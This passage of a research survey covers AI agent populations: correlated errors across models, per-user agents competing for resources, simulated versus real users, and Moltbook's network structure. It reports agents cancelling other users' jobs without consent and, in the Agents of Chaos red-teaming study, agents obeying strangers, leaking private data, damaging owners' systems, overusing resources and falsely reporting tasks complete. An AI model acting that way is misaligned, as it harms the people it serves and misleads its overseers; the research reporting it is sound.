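Three human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, would count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. Some correlation is inevitable because everyone tends to get hard questions wrong, but difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of it. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on their main dataset. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives an effective number of 1.6 for five models. That figure is weaker evidence because it counts agreement on correct answers as well as errors.

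In Hossain and colleagues' tests, using models from several vendors did little to make errors more independent. Leading models from different vendors had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing models of different capability helped more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made more mistakes, so the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

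These correlations can have serious consequences when many organisations rely on AI for similar decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the employers would have been right to reject them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out altogether, and consider the common objections to using one overstated.

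The evidence on open-ended answers is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) converted answers into vectors that represent their meaning and found that answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that two answers to the same prompt typically score 70% to 72% on this measure even when they express different ideas, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. But Schaeffer and colleagues' own test also found a strong shared preference: of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models by three vendors, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a human sample would be needed to tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

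Interaction can also reduce a group's initial variety. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents with different roles assess code, job applicants and scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores converged, drifted towards the ends of the scale and became harder to change. In hiring, one biased agent continued to influence the others after the researchers removed it. Teams that used a mix of models had the same problems.

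### When each user has a separate agent

Serving different principals creates difficulties even when the agents are identical. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users compete for a limited resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in each team ran on the same model and could message one another.

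Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Teams scored 81% to the coordinator's 92% in the merge queue, and about 71% to its 84% in the clinic. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

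Larger teams also became more passive. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, the agent that made the final commitment had nearly always been sent the special request, but the request reached its working context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

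The comparison changes more than the number of principals, because a coordinator also sees every request in one place and does not have to wait for other agents. Part of the gap therefore comes from information and timing rather than conflicting interests. Some of it is also easy to close. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can serve a group well, but someone has to give them procedures, and strangers' agents meeting on a shared platform may have none.

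Models also differed in how they treated other users. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A simulation with only Opus 5 agents would not reveal this problem or how Opus 5 agents respond when another agent cancels their work.

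### Errors in both directions

Laboratory populations of identical agents can exaggerate failures in which every agent does the same thing at once. Researchers often start these agents together with identical prompts, which is close to the worst case. In one of Ezaki and colleagues' control experiments, both servers worked throughout and GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. In each of 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. Deployed agents start at different times and have different histories, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its own swarms did.

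The environment may also break up herding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which agents showed extreme agreement on the first day. Whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, with prices, capacities and ratings all responding to the agents' actions.

But some synchronised failures will survive in a mixed population. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Deployment should weaken synchrony that comes from a shared prompt or starting time, but not synchrony that comes from a misconception common to most vendors' models.

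Simulations that use identical agents can also make the opposite error, missing misunderstandings that would arise between different agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and a partner must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let the partner see the animal. Because the players haven't agreed on what the light means, the best choice is to show the animal, which guarantees a net 5 points.

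Gemini 3 Pro regularly used the light to mean "cat", which works when its partner is another copy of Gemini 3 Pro. But when GPT-5.2 was the partner, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog" and described this as the natural convention in its written reasoning. A laboratory that ran only Gemini agents would have recorded excellent coordination and missed this mismatch.

Copies of a model can also fail to communicate. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to reveal the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. Giving different models the same short written guide to coordination led them to choose the safe 5 points, but independent developers would first have to adopt a common guide.

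Models from different vendors seem to share many errors but differ in arbitrary conventions and in how they treat others. Agents in a mixed population can therefore make the same mistakes and also misunderstand each other. Few laboratories have looked for both problems together, though one Emergence World town mixed four models and some pricing experiments mix different sellers.

### How concentrated deployments are

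The effect of concentration depends on how different the available models are. Let h be the chance that two randomly chosen agents run on the same model. In a very large population, the average correlation is h × ρ_same + (1 − h) × ρ_different, and the effective number is 1 divided by that average. Suppose copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.6 and different models have a correlation of 0.4, which is close to the figure for leading models from different vendors. Replacing a single model with ten equally popular ones then raises the effective number only from 1.7 to 2.4. If the correlation between different models were 0.07, the same change would raise it to about 8.

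Nobody has published h for deployed agents, and the available substitutes give conflicting results. Measured by revenue and spending, the market is highly concentrated. The Information ran the headline *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56% and found Anthropic's models in production at 44% of those companies. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model at the time of the survey, so the shares have probably changed.

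Individual companies are less uniform than those figures suggest. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports from the same survey that 81% of companies used at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Many also kept using older models. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers used its newest ones, so deployed populations vary in capability even among models from the same vendor.

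Usage looks much more varied when measured by the amount of text processed, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors' models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), an investor's blog post updated at the end of August, reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of a recent week's volume. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* counted 99 models across 30 applications. The most heavily used, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, handled about 15% of the text, so h, measured by text, was at most 0.15. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for about a third of the estimated cost, which shows how much prices can distort a measure based on spending. OpenRouter's data probably overstate the variety of the whole market, because the service appeals to customers who want to switch between models.

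Principals may be more concentrated than models. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, citing data from the payments company Ramp, reports that 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers bring in 80% of their enterprise revenue. If the number of agents is roughly proportional to spending, a large share of them act for a small number of organisations, and each organisation can give all its agents the same instructions on the same day.

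## What is missing when no people take part

In most experiments, researchers write the prompts, start the agents and leave them alone until the run ends. Deployed agents have owners who set their goals, prompt them along the way, correct them and switch them off. An organisation that can give thousands of agents the same instructions in a day can also correct them all the next day. Other people copy what agents do, exploit them for profit or attack them. The table shows how leaving out each activity is likely to distort a simulation.

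| What people do | A simulation without it looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents goals | Safer on conflict and privacy, more dangerous on herding | Real owners want incompatible things and have secrets, but their variety also breaks up synchronised behaviour |
| Prompt agents along the way | Safer | People push agents into actions that the agents would not start themselves |
| Correct agents | More dangerous | Small faults repeat that an owner would have fixed |
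| Switch agents off | More dangerous | Runaway activity continues until the experiment ends |
| Imitate agents | Safer | Nobody carries an agent's mistake to other places |
| Exploit agents | Safer | Nobody profits from flooding a platform or misleading a customer's agent |
| Attack agents | Safer | Nobody is looking for weaknesses |

The row on imitation is based only on reasoning, because evidence is scarce. A simulation without people tends to overstate accidents that an owner would notice and stop, and to understate harm that somebody wants to cause. These biases don't cancel out, because they affect different failures.

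Human correction can greatly reduce the number of active faults. If λ new faults appear each day and each lasts T days before someone fixes it, about λT faults are active at any time. With two new faults a day and three days to fix each one, about six are active. If nobody fixes them, a two-week simulation ends with 28. Managers who override an algorithm's price recommendations provide this kind of protection, as do developers who change an agent after reading about its failures, but they can correct only the faults they notice.

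### What agents take from their owners

Owners influence agents even when they give no orders. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and compared each pair on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents without a public description, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. But owners can write private configuration files, so deliberate instruction may explain part of the resemblance.

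In the same study, 34.6% of agents revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, including their occupations, health and finances. A laboratory agent with no real owner has no such information to reveal, so researchers will miss the problem unless they plant some.

### How much of Moltbook was human

In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to claim consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of this came from people. The OpenClaw software wakes each agent on a regular cycle, called a heartbeat, which on Moltbook lasts at least four hours. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

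CV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval.

Li classified accounts by the coefficient of variation (CV) of the time between their posts, which is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours. Li treated accounts with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The data covered 55,932 accounts over 14 days, but only 9,838 had the five posts that Li required. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

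Li looked for the origins of six viral themes and attributed four to people: consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and hostility to humans. The first three began with irregular accounts. The account that started the fourth had an ambiguous CV of 0.88, but hostile posts became seven times rarer after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. A fifth theme, agents' talk of "my human", came from suggestions in Moltbook's instructions. The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

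No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Li could classify only four of the six originators by their timing. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Posting can also be irregular for reasons other than human involvement. An agent may wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability q each time it wakes, the average gap is 1/q cycles and the standard deviation is √(1 − q)/q cycles, so the CV is √(1 − q). Such an agent counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. A single long gap can raise the CV even more. Ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, produce a CV of about 1.5. A perfectly regular agent would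 then count as human-influenced, unless the calculation excludes the shutdown.

*Autoreflection* (2026) lists further causes, including mentions by other agents, failed requests and closed laptops, and concludes that irregular timing can't prove human authorship, although regular timing can prove automation. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active long-lasting accounts and found irregular timing in 99, though their typical gaps of under four minutes strongly suggest automation. That analysis included comments, which Li left out, so it doesn't test Li's measure directly.

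Li mainly checks the method against the shutdown, when Moltbook cancelled every agent's login credentials. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but the final classification puts the overall share at 54.8%, which makes the difference much smaller. Elsewhere, Li writes that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no manual help, which contradicts the main argument.

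Nobody has a set of posts of known origin to test the method on. Neither the content of the posts nor the type of owner showed any relationship with timing. In a version released five days earlier, Li had reported that both were related to timing, and had classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. A few more days of data and some changes to the method altered the result considerably.

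Other evidence of human involvement is stronger than the timing data. Li recounts that a security hole let people post directly as any agent, and that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed Moltbook's agent check to run spam and manipulation campaigns. Four accounts, probably under one operator, wrote 32% of the comments Li collected from the first ten days, nearly all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. These accounts ran automatically but served a human purpose, so they fit neither of Li's categories well.

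People clearly drove some of Moltbook's best-known episodes, but how much of its activity they caused is unknown. A researcher who compares Moltbook with a sealed simulation could therefore mistake the effect of human prompting for an effect of population size.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

Researchers studying Moltbook have to guess what people did, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues could observe it in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, persistent memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

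In the eleven case studies, agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, damaged their owners' systems, used resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to other agents. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. Several of these failures could happen only because someone wanted something the owner would refuse, so the same six agents would probably have looked much safer in a simulation without people.

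People also kept the agents working. They initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the tools that would have let them act on a schedule. People also restarted scheduled jobs that had failed, so without them some activity would have stopped altogether. They corrected mistakes too. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering the same messages, and people spent several days refining the instruction. Without them the loop could have continued. Other times, agents reported tasks as complete when they were not, which makes it harder for an owner to know that anything needs correcting.

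Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They gave the agents wider powers than the default settings allow and did not follow OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people off an agent's direct channels. How often deployed agents fail in these ways depends partly on how many real owners ignore the same advice.

### Simulated customers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many tests have a language model play the human part. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks this practice on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. It compares 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, all with the same agent.

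The customer simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They supplied all the details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues scored resemblance to people from 0 to 100, based on behaviour, outcomes and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The human participants played roles from written instructions, so real customers with their own money at stake may be even harder to imitate.

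*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Subtracting a fixed amount from simulated success rates would therefore not correct them.

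### Right on average, wrong in detail

A simulation can match the average behaviour of a human group while getting the individuals wrong. If a group cooperates 40% of the time, every member may cooperate in 40% of rounds, or 40% of members may always cooperate while the rest never do. These two groups can respond differently to the same change. For example, a rule that expels anyone who never cooperates would remove nobody from the first group and 60% of the second.

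In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models replay a Prisoner's Dilemma that human volunteers had played on a network. In each round, a player either cooperates with all of its neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators earn 7 points each, a defector earns 10 against a cooperator, and players otherwise earn nothing. The game was played on two networks, a lattice of 625 players with about four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

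Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The researchers chose it for its closeness to the human data, so the match on the average is partly a result of selection. On the lattice, the simulated players also varied much less from one another than people did. People cooperated in 36.8% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals, while the simulated players cooperated in 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. On the other network the standard deviations were close, at 14.8 points for the simulated players and 15.8 for people.

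A simulation whose agents vary too little misses the unusual individuals who may cause much of the trouble. If cooperation rates in both lattice populations followed a bell curve, about 6% of people would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds, compared with only 0.3% of simulated players, even though simulated players cooperate less on average.

The simulated players' decision rules were also wrong. On the lattice, simulated players that had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random made the round-to-round fluctuations on both fixed networks more like those among people, but did not correct the rules.

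Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found a similar pattern in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. They tested 11 models on nine experiments with known human results. The best models reproduced the human effects in seven of the nine, but the models' answers tended to cluster around a few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread explained over 70% of the gap between its answers and the human data in four experiments. Asking that model to explain its reasoning first mainly shifted its average answer and had little effect on the spread.

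One of the nine experiments shows how a model can produce the right effect for the wrong reason. Customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. When some customers may know the product's quality, the others should read a short wait, like an empty restaurant, as a bad sign and a longer wait as a good one. Each model showed only one of these predicted effects when informed customers were present. GPT-4's purchase rate at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 11.7%, but it treated longer waits only as a drawback. DeepSeek-V3's purchase rate at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but it kept buying at the shortest wait. A test at a single waiting time could have suggested that either model reasoned about queues as people do. Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now old and included no dedicated reasoning models, so newer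 ones may do better.

The mismatch can also grow during an experiment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open-weight models on five kinds of game in 9,115 runs. In one game, four players receive 20 points each round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. People typically give about half in the first round and only about 15% by the tenth. Eight of 11 models came within ten percentage points of the human figure in the first round, but none did in the tenth, when seven models were giving more than they had at the start. A simple formula in which players respond to what others give reproduced the human decline, but ten of the 11 language models did not.

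Testing a safeguard on simulated people may therefore give misleading results. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, contributions rose when players could pay to punish one another. With the models, the same option significantly reduced final contributions in four of nine cases, by as much as 53% of the endowment. A laboratory that relied on those four models could reject a rule that works on people. Listing two actions in the opposite order, an irrelevant change, also reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models.

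The errors go in both directions. Llama 4 cooperated less than people did on the lattice, while ten of Bin Tareaf's 12 models cooperated more than people usually do in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The same deployment could therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on which model simulates the people.

### People and bots in the same group

Researchers can avoid these problems by including real people in the experiment. In a 2017 study by Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, 4,000 people in networks of 20 each tried to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. Some networks also included three simple bots. When the bots held central positions and occasionally chose at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%. The random choices helped break stalemates in which some neighbours still shared a colour but no player could improve matters alone.

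The bots also changed how people played with one another, which added to the improvement. A simulation with only bots could not have shown that effect. Knowing the bots' rules would not have been enough to predict it either, because the benefit also depended on the bots' positions in the network.

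## Who interacts with whom

The bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment helped people most when the bots held central positions. Researchers who build a laboratory population of AI agents choose each agent's position by deciding which agents can observe, message or affect which others. These connections make up the interaction network. An agent's degree is the number of others it has contact with, and a hub is an agent whose degree is far above what is typical.

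Three simple arrangements are common in laboratories. In the naming game, a program pairs agents at random, so over a long run each agent meets every other about equally often. In the majority-following experiments, each agent sees a list of everyone's opinions. Both arrangements give every agent the same number of connections, so neither can produce a hub. In other laboratories, the agents read and write in one shared place, such as the code repository in Anthropic's game-building swarms, and that place is a hub even though it isn't an agent.

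More connections don't always help a discovery spread. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) describes groups of GPT-3.5 agents that crafted new items and could copy one another. Agents that saw the whole group took longer to copy a neighbour's discovery than agents whose neighbours changed over time, possibly because they had more to copy and longer prompts to read. Newer models cope better with long prompts than GPT-3.5 does.

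In deployment, an agent's contacts depend on what a feed shows it, which services its owner connects and who happens to write to it, rather than being assigned evenly. In the deployed networks that researchers have measured, some agents have far more contacts than others, and this inequality alone can determine whether a behaviour spreads.

### The threshold for contagion

Suppose agents copy a harmful trick from their contacts, later drop it, and can then pick it up again. Let λ be the rate at which the trick passes along one link, divided by the rate at which agents drop it. At λ = 0.05, an agent has roughly a 5% chance of passing the trick to any given contact before dropping it. If every agent has k contacts, each agent with the trick at first passes it to about λk others, so the trick persists only if λ is greater than 1/k.

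Unequal degrees make spreading easier, because agents with many contacts are more likely both to catch the trick and to pass it on. Let P(k) be the share of agents with degree k, and let angle brackets stand for an average over all agents. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. The average degree of the agent at the end of a link is therefore

Σ k × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

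and each early case leads to about λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ new ones. Setting that number to one gives the threshold that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani use in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*:

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

The formula assumes an uncorrelated network, in which an agent's degree says nothing about the degrees of its contacts.

Suppose agents in two populations have ten contacts on average. In the first, every agent has exactly ten, so the mean square is 100 and the threshold is 10/100 = 0.1. In the second, the number of contacts varies and the mean square is 1,000, so the threshold is 10/1,000 = 0.01. A behaviour that spreads at 0.05 dies out in the first population, where each case leads to 0.5 new cases on average, and persists in the second, where each leads to five.

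A few hubs are enough to produce a mean square of 1,000. If 99% of agents have about 7 contacts and 1% have about 308, the average is 10 and the mean square is close to 1,000. Researchers who drew 30 agents at random from this population would get no hub 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). They would then see only agents with about 7 contacts, put the threshold near 0.14 and wrongly conclude that the behaviour would die out. Even if the sample included a hub, that hub could have at most 29 contacts inside the laboratory.

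The threshold can also fall as a network grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few agents have far more contacts than is typical, and the highest contact counts tend to be larger in larger populations. Suppose every agent has at least two contacts and the probability of having k contacts, P(k), is proportional to k^(−2.5). The most connected of N agents then has about 2N^(2/3) contacts, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's analysis gives a threshold of 1/(2N^(1/3)).

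| Agents | Largest degree | Average degree | Threshold | Threshold if all degrees were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.4 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5.9 | 0.005 | 0.17 |

A behaviour that spreads at a rate of 0.02 would die out among 30 or 1,000 agents but persist among a million. The average degree barely changes between these populations, so it is almost no help in predicting the difference. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that calculations that treat all contacts as equal can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

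This result is less alarming than it looks because, just above the threshold, only a tiny share of a large heavy-tailed population carries the behaviour at any time. The threshold also depends on more than the degree distribution. In *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008) constructed heavy-tailed networks whose threshold does not vanish however large they grow. In those networks, hubs connect mainly to agents with few contacts, and typical paths between agents are long.

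### What the Moltbook studies measured

Most network studies of Moltbook draw a link from one agent to another when the first comments on something the second wrote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days. Agents replied to an average of 11.7 others, but the median was one, so a few prolific commenters accounted for a large share of the links. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 days and includes an account that had commented on posts by 3,473 others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) maps the network as it stood on 2 February, when 10% of the agents had received nearly half of all links.

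Later studies cover longer periods. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create communities. The table compares these studies with two earlier ones, the 40-day analysis in *Form Without Function* and the eight-month record that De Marzo and colleagues collected.

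| Study | Period | Concentration | Reciprocity | Depth of threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Ten communities held 85.1% of posts | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | 1% of accounts received 97.0% of upvotes | About 1% | Replies to comments not collected |
| Hou and Ji | To 2 February | 10% of agents received nearly half of incoming links | Low, no figure | No figure |
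| *Form Without Function* | 40 days | One community held 63.4% of posts | 3.3% | 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | Six months | Agents kept to fewer communities than Reddit users did | Lower than on Reddit | No figure |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Eight months | Heavy tails in comments per post and posts per community | No figure | Median depth of 3 in threads of 25 to 99 comments |

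The studies agree that activity and attention are extremely concentrated, though spam accounts for some of the concentration. One community held 63.4% of posts, and almost two-thirds of those were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

The studies also agree that exchanges are mostly one-way, but their figures for reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions, differ by a factor of twenty. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Holtz included replies to comments, while Price and colleagues had only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post. Their data left out an agent's replies to commenters under its own post, so their 1% figure is a lower bound. The 3.3% figure covers 40 days, during which most agents left and could no longer reply, so the longer window may have lowered it.

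All three figures are below the 22% to 70% that these papers cite for human platforms. Holtz's figure is about 100 times what randomly placed links would produce and just below the 22%, which comes from Twitter and measures mutual follows rather than replies. Early Moltbook agents did reply to one another, but less often than people usually do.

Estimates of how many threads are flat, with no replies to any comment, differ partly because they cover threads of different sizes. *Form Without Function* reports that 85.6% of threads with comments were flat, while De Marzo and colleagues found only 13.2%. The median thread in the 40-day data had two commenters, whereas De Marzo and colleagues measured flatness only in discussions with at least 25 comments. Small threads have little opportunity to branch. Large threads branch a little, but a tenfold increase in comments multiplies the depth by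 only about 1.3.

Reported figures for clustering, or how often two contacts of the same agent are also in contact with each other, are harder to reconcile. Holtz reports 0.470 when averaging over agents and 0.043 when pooling every pair of contacts in the network. Both can be right because only the average counts every agent equally. An agent whose only two contacts are connected scores 1 but adds just one pair to the pool, while a hub with 1,000 contacts adds 499,500, few of them connected. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) gives an average of 0.109, far below Holtz's 0.470. Hou and Ji find more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they examined, yet fewer connected groups of three than in random networks with the same degrees. A simulation calibrated to Moltbook's clustering could therefore look very different depending on which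 paper's figure it uses.

### Does Moltbook have a contagion threshold?

De Marzo and colleagues go too far in concluding that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold, and that misinformation could therefore persist indefinitely and reach the whole population through hubs. A finite network has a threshold, even if it is very low. The heavy tails they report are in comments per post and in posts and subscribers per community, not in the degrees used in the threshold formula. Over eight months, comments per post also fit a thinner-tailed distribution better than the pure power law seen at launch.

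In Price and colleagues' network, one hub strongly affects the threshold the formula gives, so the formula may mislead. Agents commented on the posts of about 7.8 others on average. If every agent had commented on the posts of the same number of others, the mean square of that number would be about 60. One account commented on the posts of 3,473 others, which alone adds about 857 to the mean square. Applied mechanically, the formula would put the threshold below 0.01.

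But a comment is evidence that the commenter saw the post, so ideas travel from the poster to the commenter. An account that comments on thousands of posts is highly exposed to other agents' ideas, but it can pass on little unless others read it. With one-way links, the same reasoning replaces k² with the number of agents an agent reads multiplied by the number that read it:

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in × k_out⟩.

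Most active accounts either received comments from many more agents than they commented on, or the reverse. One prominent account received comments from 288 agents and commented on 12, for a product of 3,456. Another was an exception, receiving comments from 423 agents and commenting on 401, for a product of 169,623. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how strongly they acted as commenters and as targets of comments, and no account appeared in both top-20 lists. This makes it harder for content to spread through replies than the heavy tails suggest.

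The few accounts that both read and write widely would then matter most. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) instead stresses agents with many outgoing links, whose removal breaks up the network most. This doesn't show that those agents spread ideas. Nobody can yet calculate Moltbook's threshold, because agents also read posts without commenting and comment on posts without being influenced by them.

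### What a few weeks of data leave out

A map that accumulates links over time can show routes that no idea could have taken. Suppose agent C reads agent A on Monday, and A reads agent B on Tuesday. The map connects B to C through A, but B's idea can reach C by that route only if C reads A again. This matters a great deal on Moltbook, where the median account in Price and colleagues' data was active for 2.48 minutes. Holtz found that two agents were 2.91 steps apart on average, which suggests rapid spread only if the agents in between were still active to pass ideas on.

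Early studies also sampled the site during an unusual burst of activity. In Holtz's data, agents created 98% of the 4,532 communities on a single day, and only 486 communities had received a post by the end of the three and a half days. In the 40-day data, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive at least two days before the end. The number of communities receiving posts each week peaked at about 3,400 and then fell to less than a tenth of that. By autumn, only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

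Moltbook communities that survived also drifted away from the topics in their names. Di Ciocco and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between each community's name and its posts. The average distance was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit, and over the six months it grew on Moltbook but stayed fairly stable on Reddit. Moltbook communities that shared many users were also less similar in topic than their Reddit counterparts. Their average similarity was 0.426, against 0.347 for random groupings, while the Reddit figures were 0.609 and 0.344. Researchers who assign agents to topical communities and expect them to stay on topic are therefore modelling something closer to Reddit than to Moltbook.

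None of these records separates the habits of agents from the influence of their owners or the site's design. They also cover only one platform's network, and an agent marketplace or a company's internal swarm could be organised quite differently.

### Hubs that are not agents

Moltbook's most important hub is an instruction file on its server, which doesn't appear in the reply network. Each agent regularly downloads the file and follows it as a checklist. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the download interval from a few hours to 30 minutes. An error or a malicious line in the file could now reach nearly every active agent within half an hour, without any agent copying another.

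Changes to the site's instruction files suggest how much the files influence agents' behaviour. On 8 February, new rules limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign of the checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site that was changing quickly for other reasons, so the exact effects are uncertain. Advice that stayed outside the checklist, such as encouragement to upvote good posts, had little visible effect.

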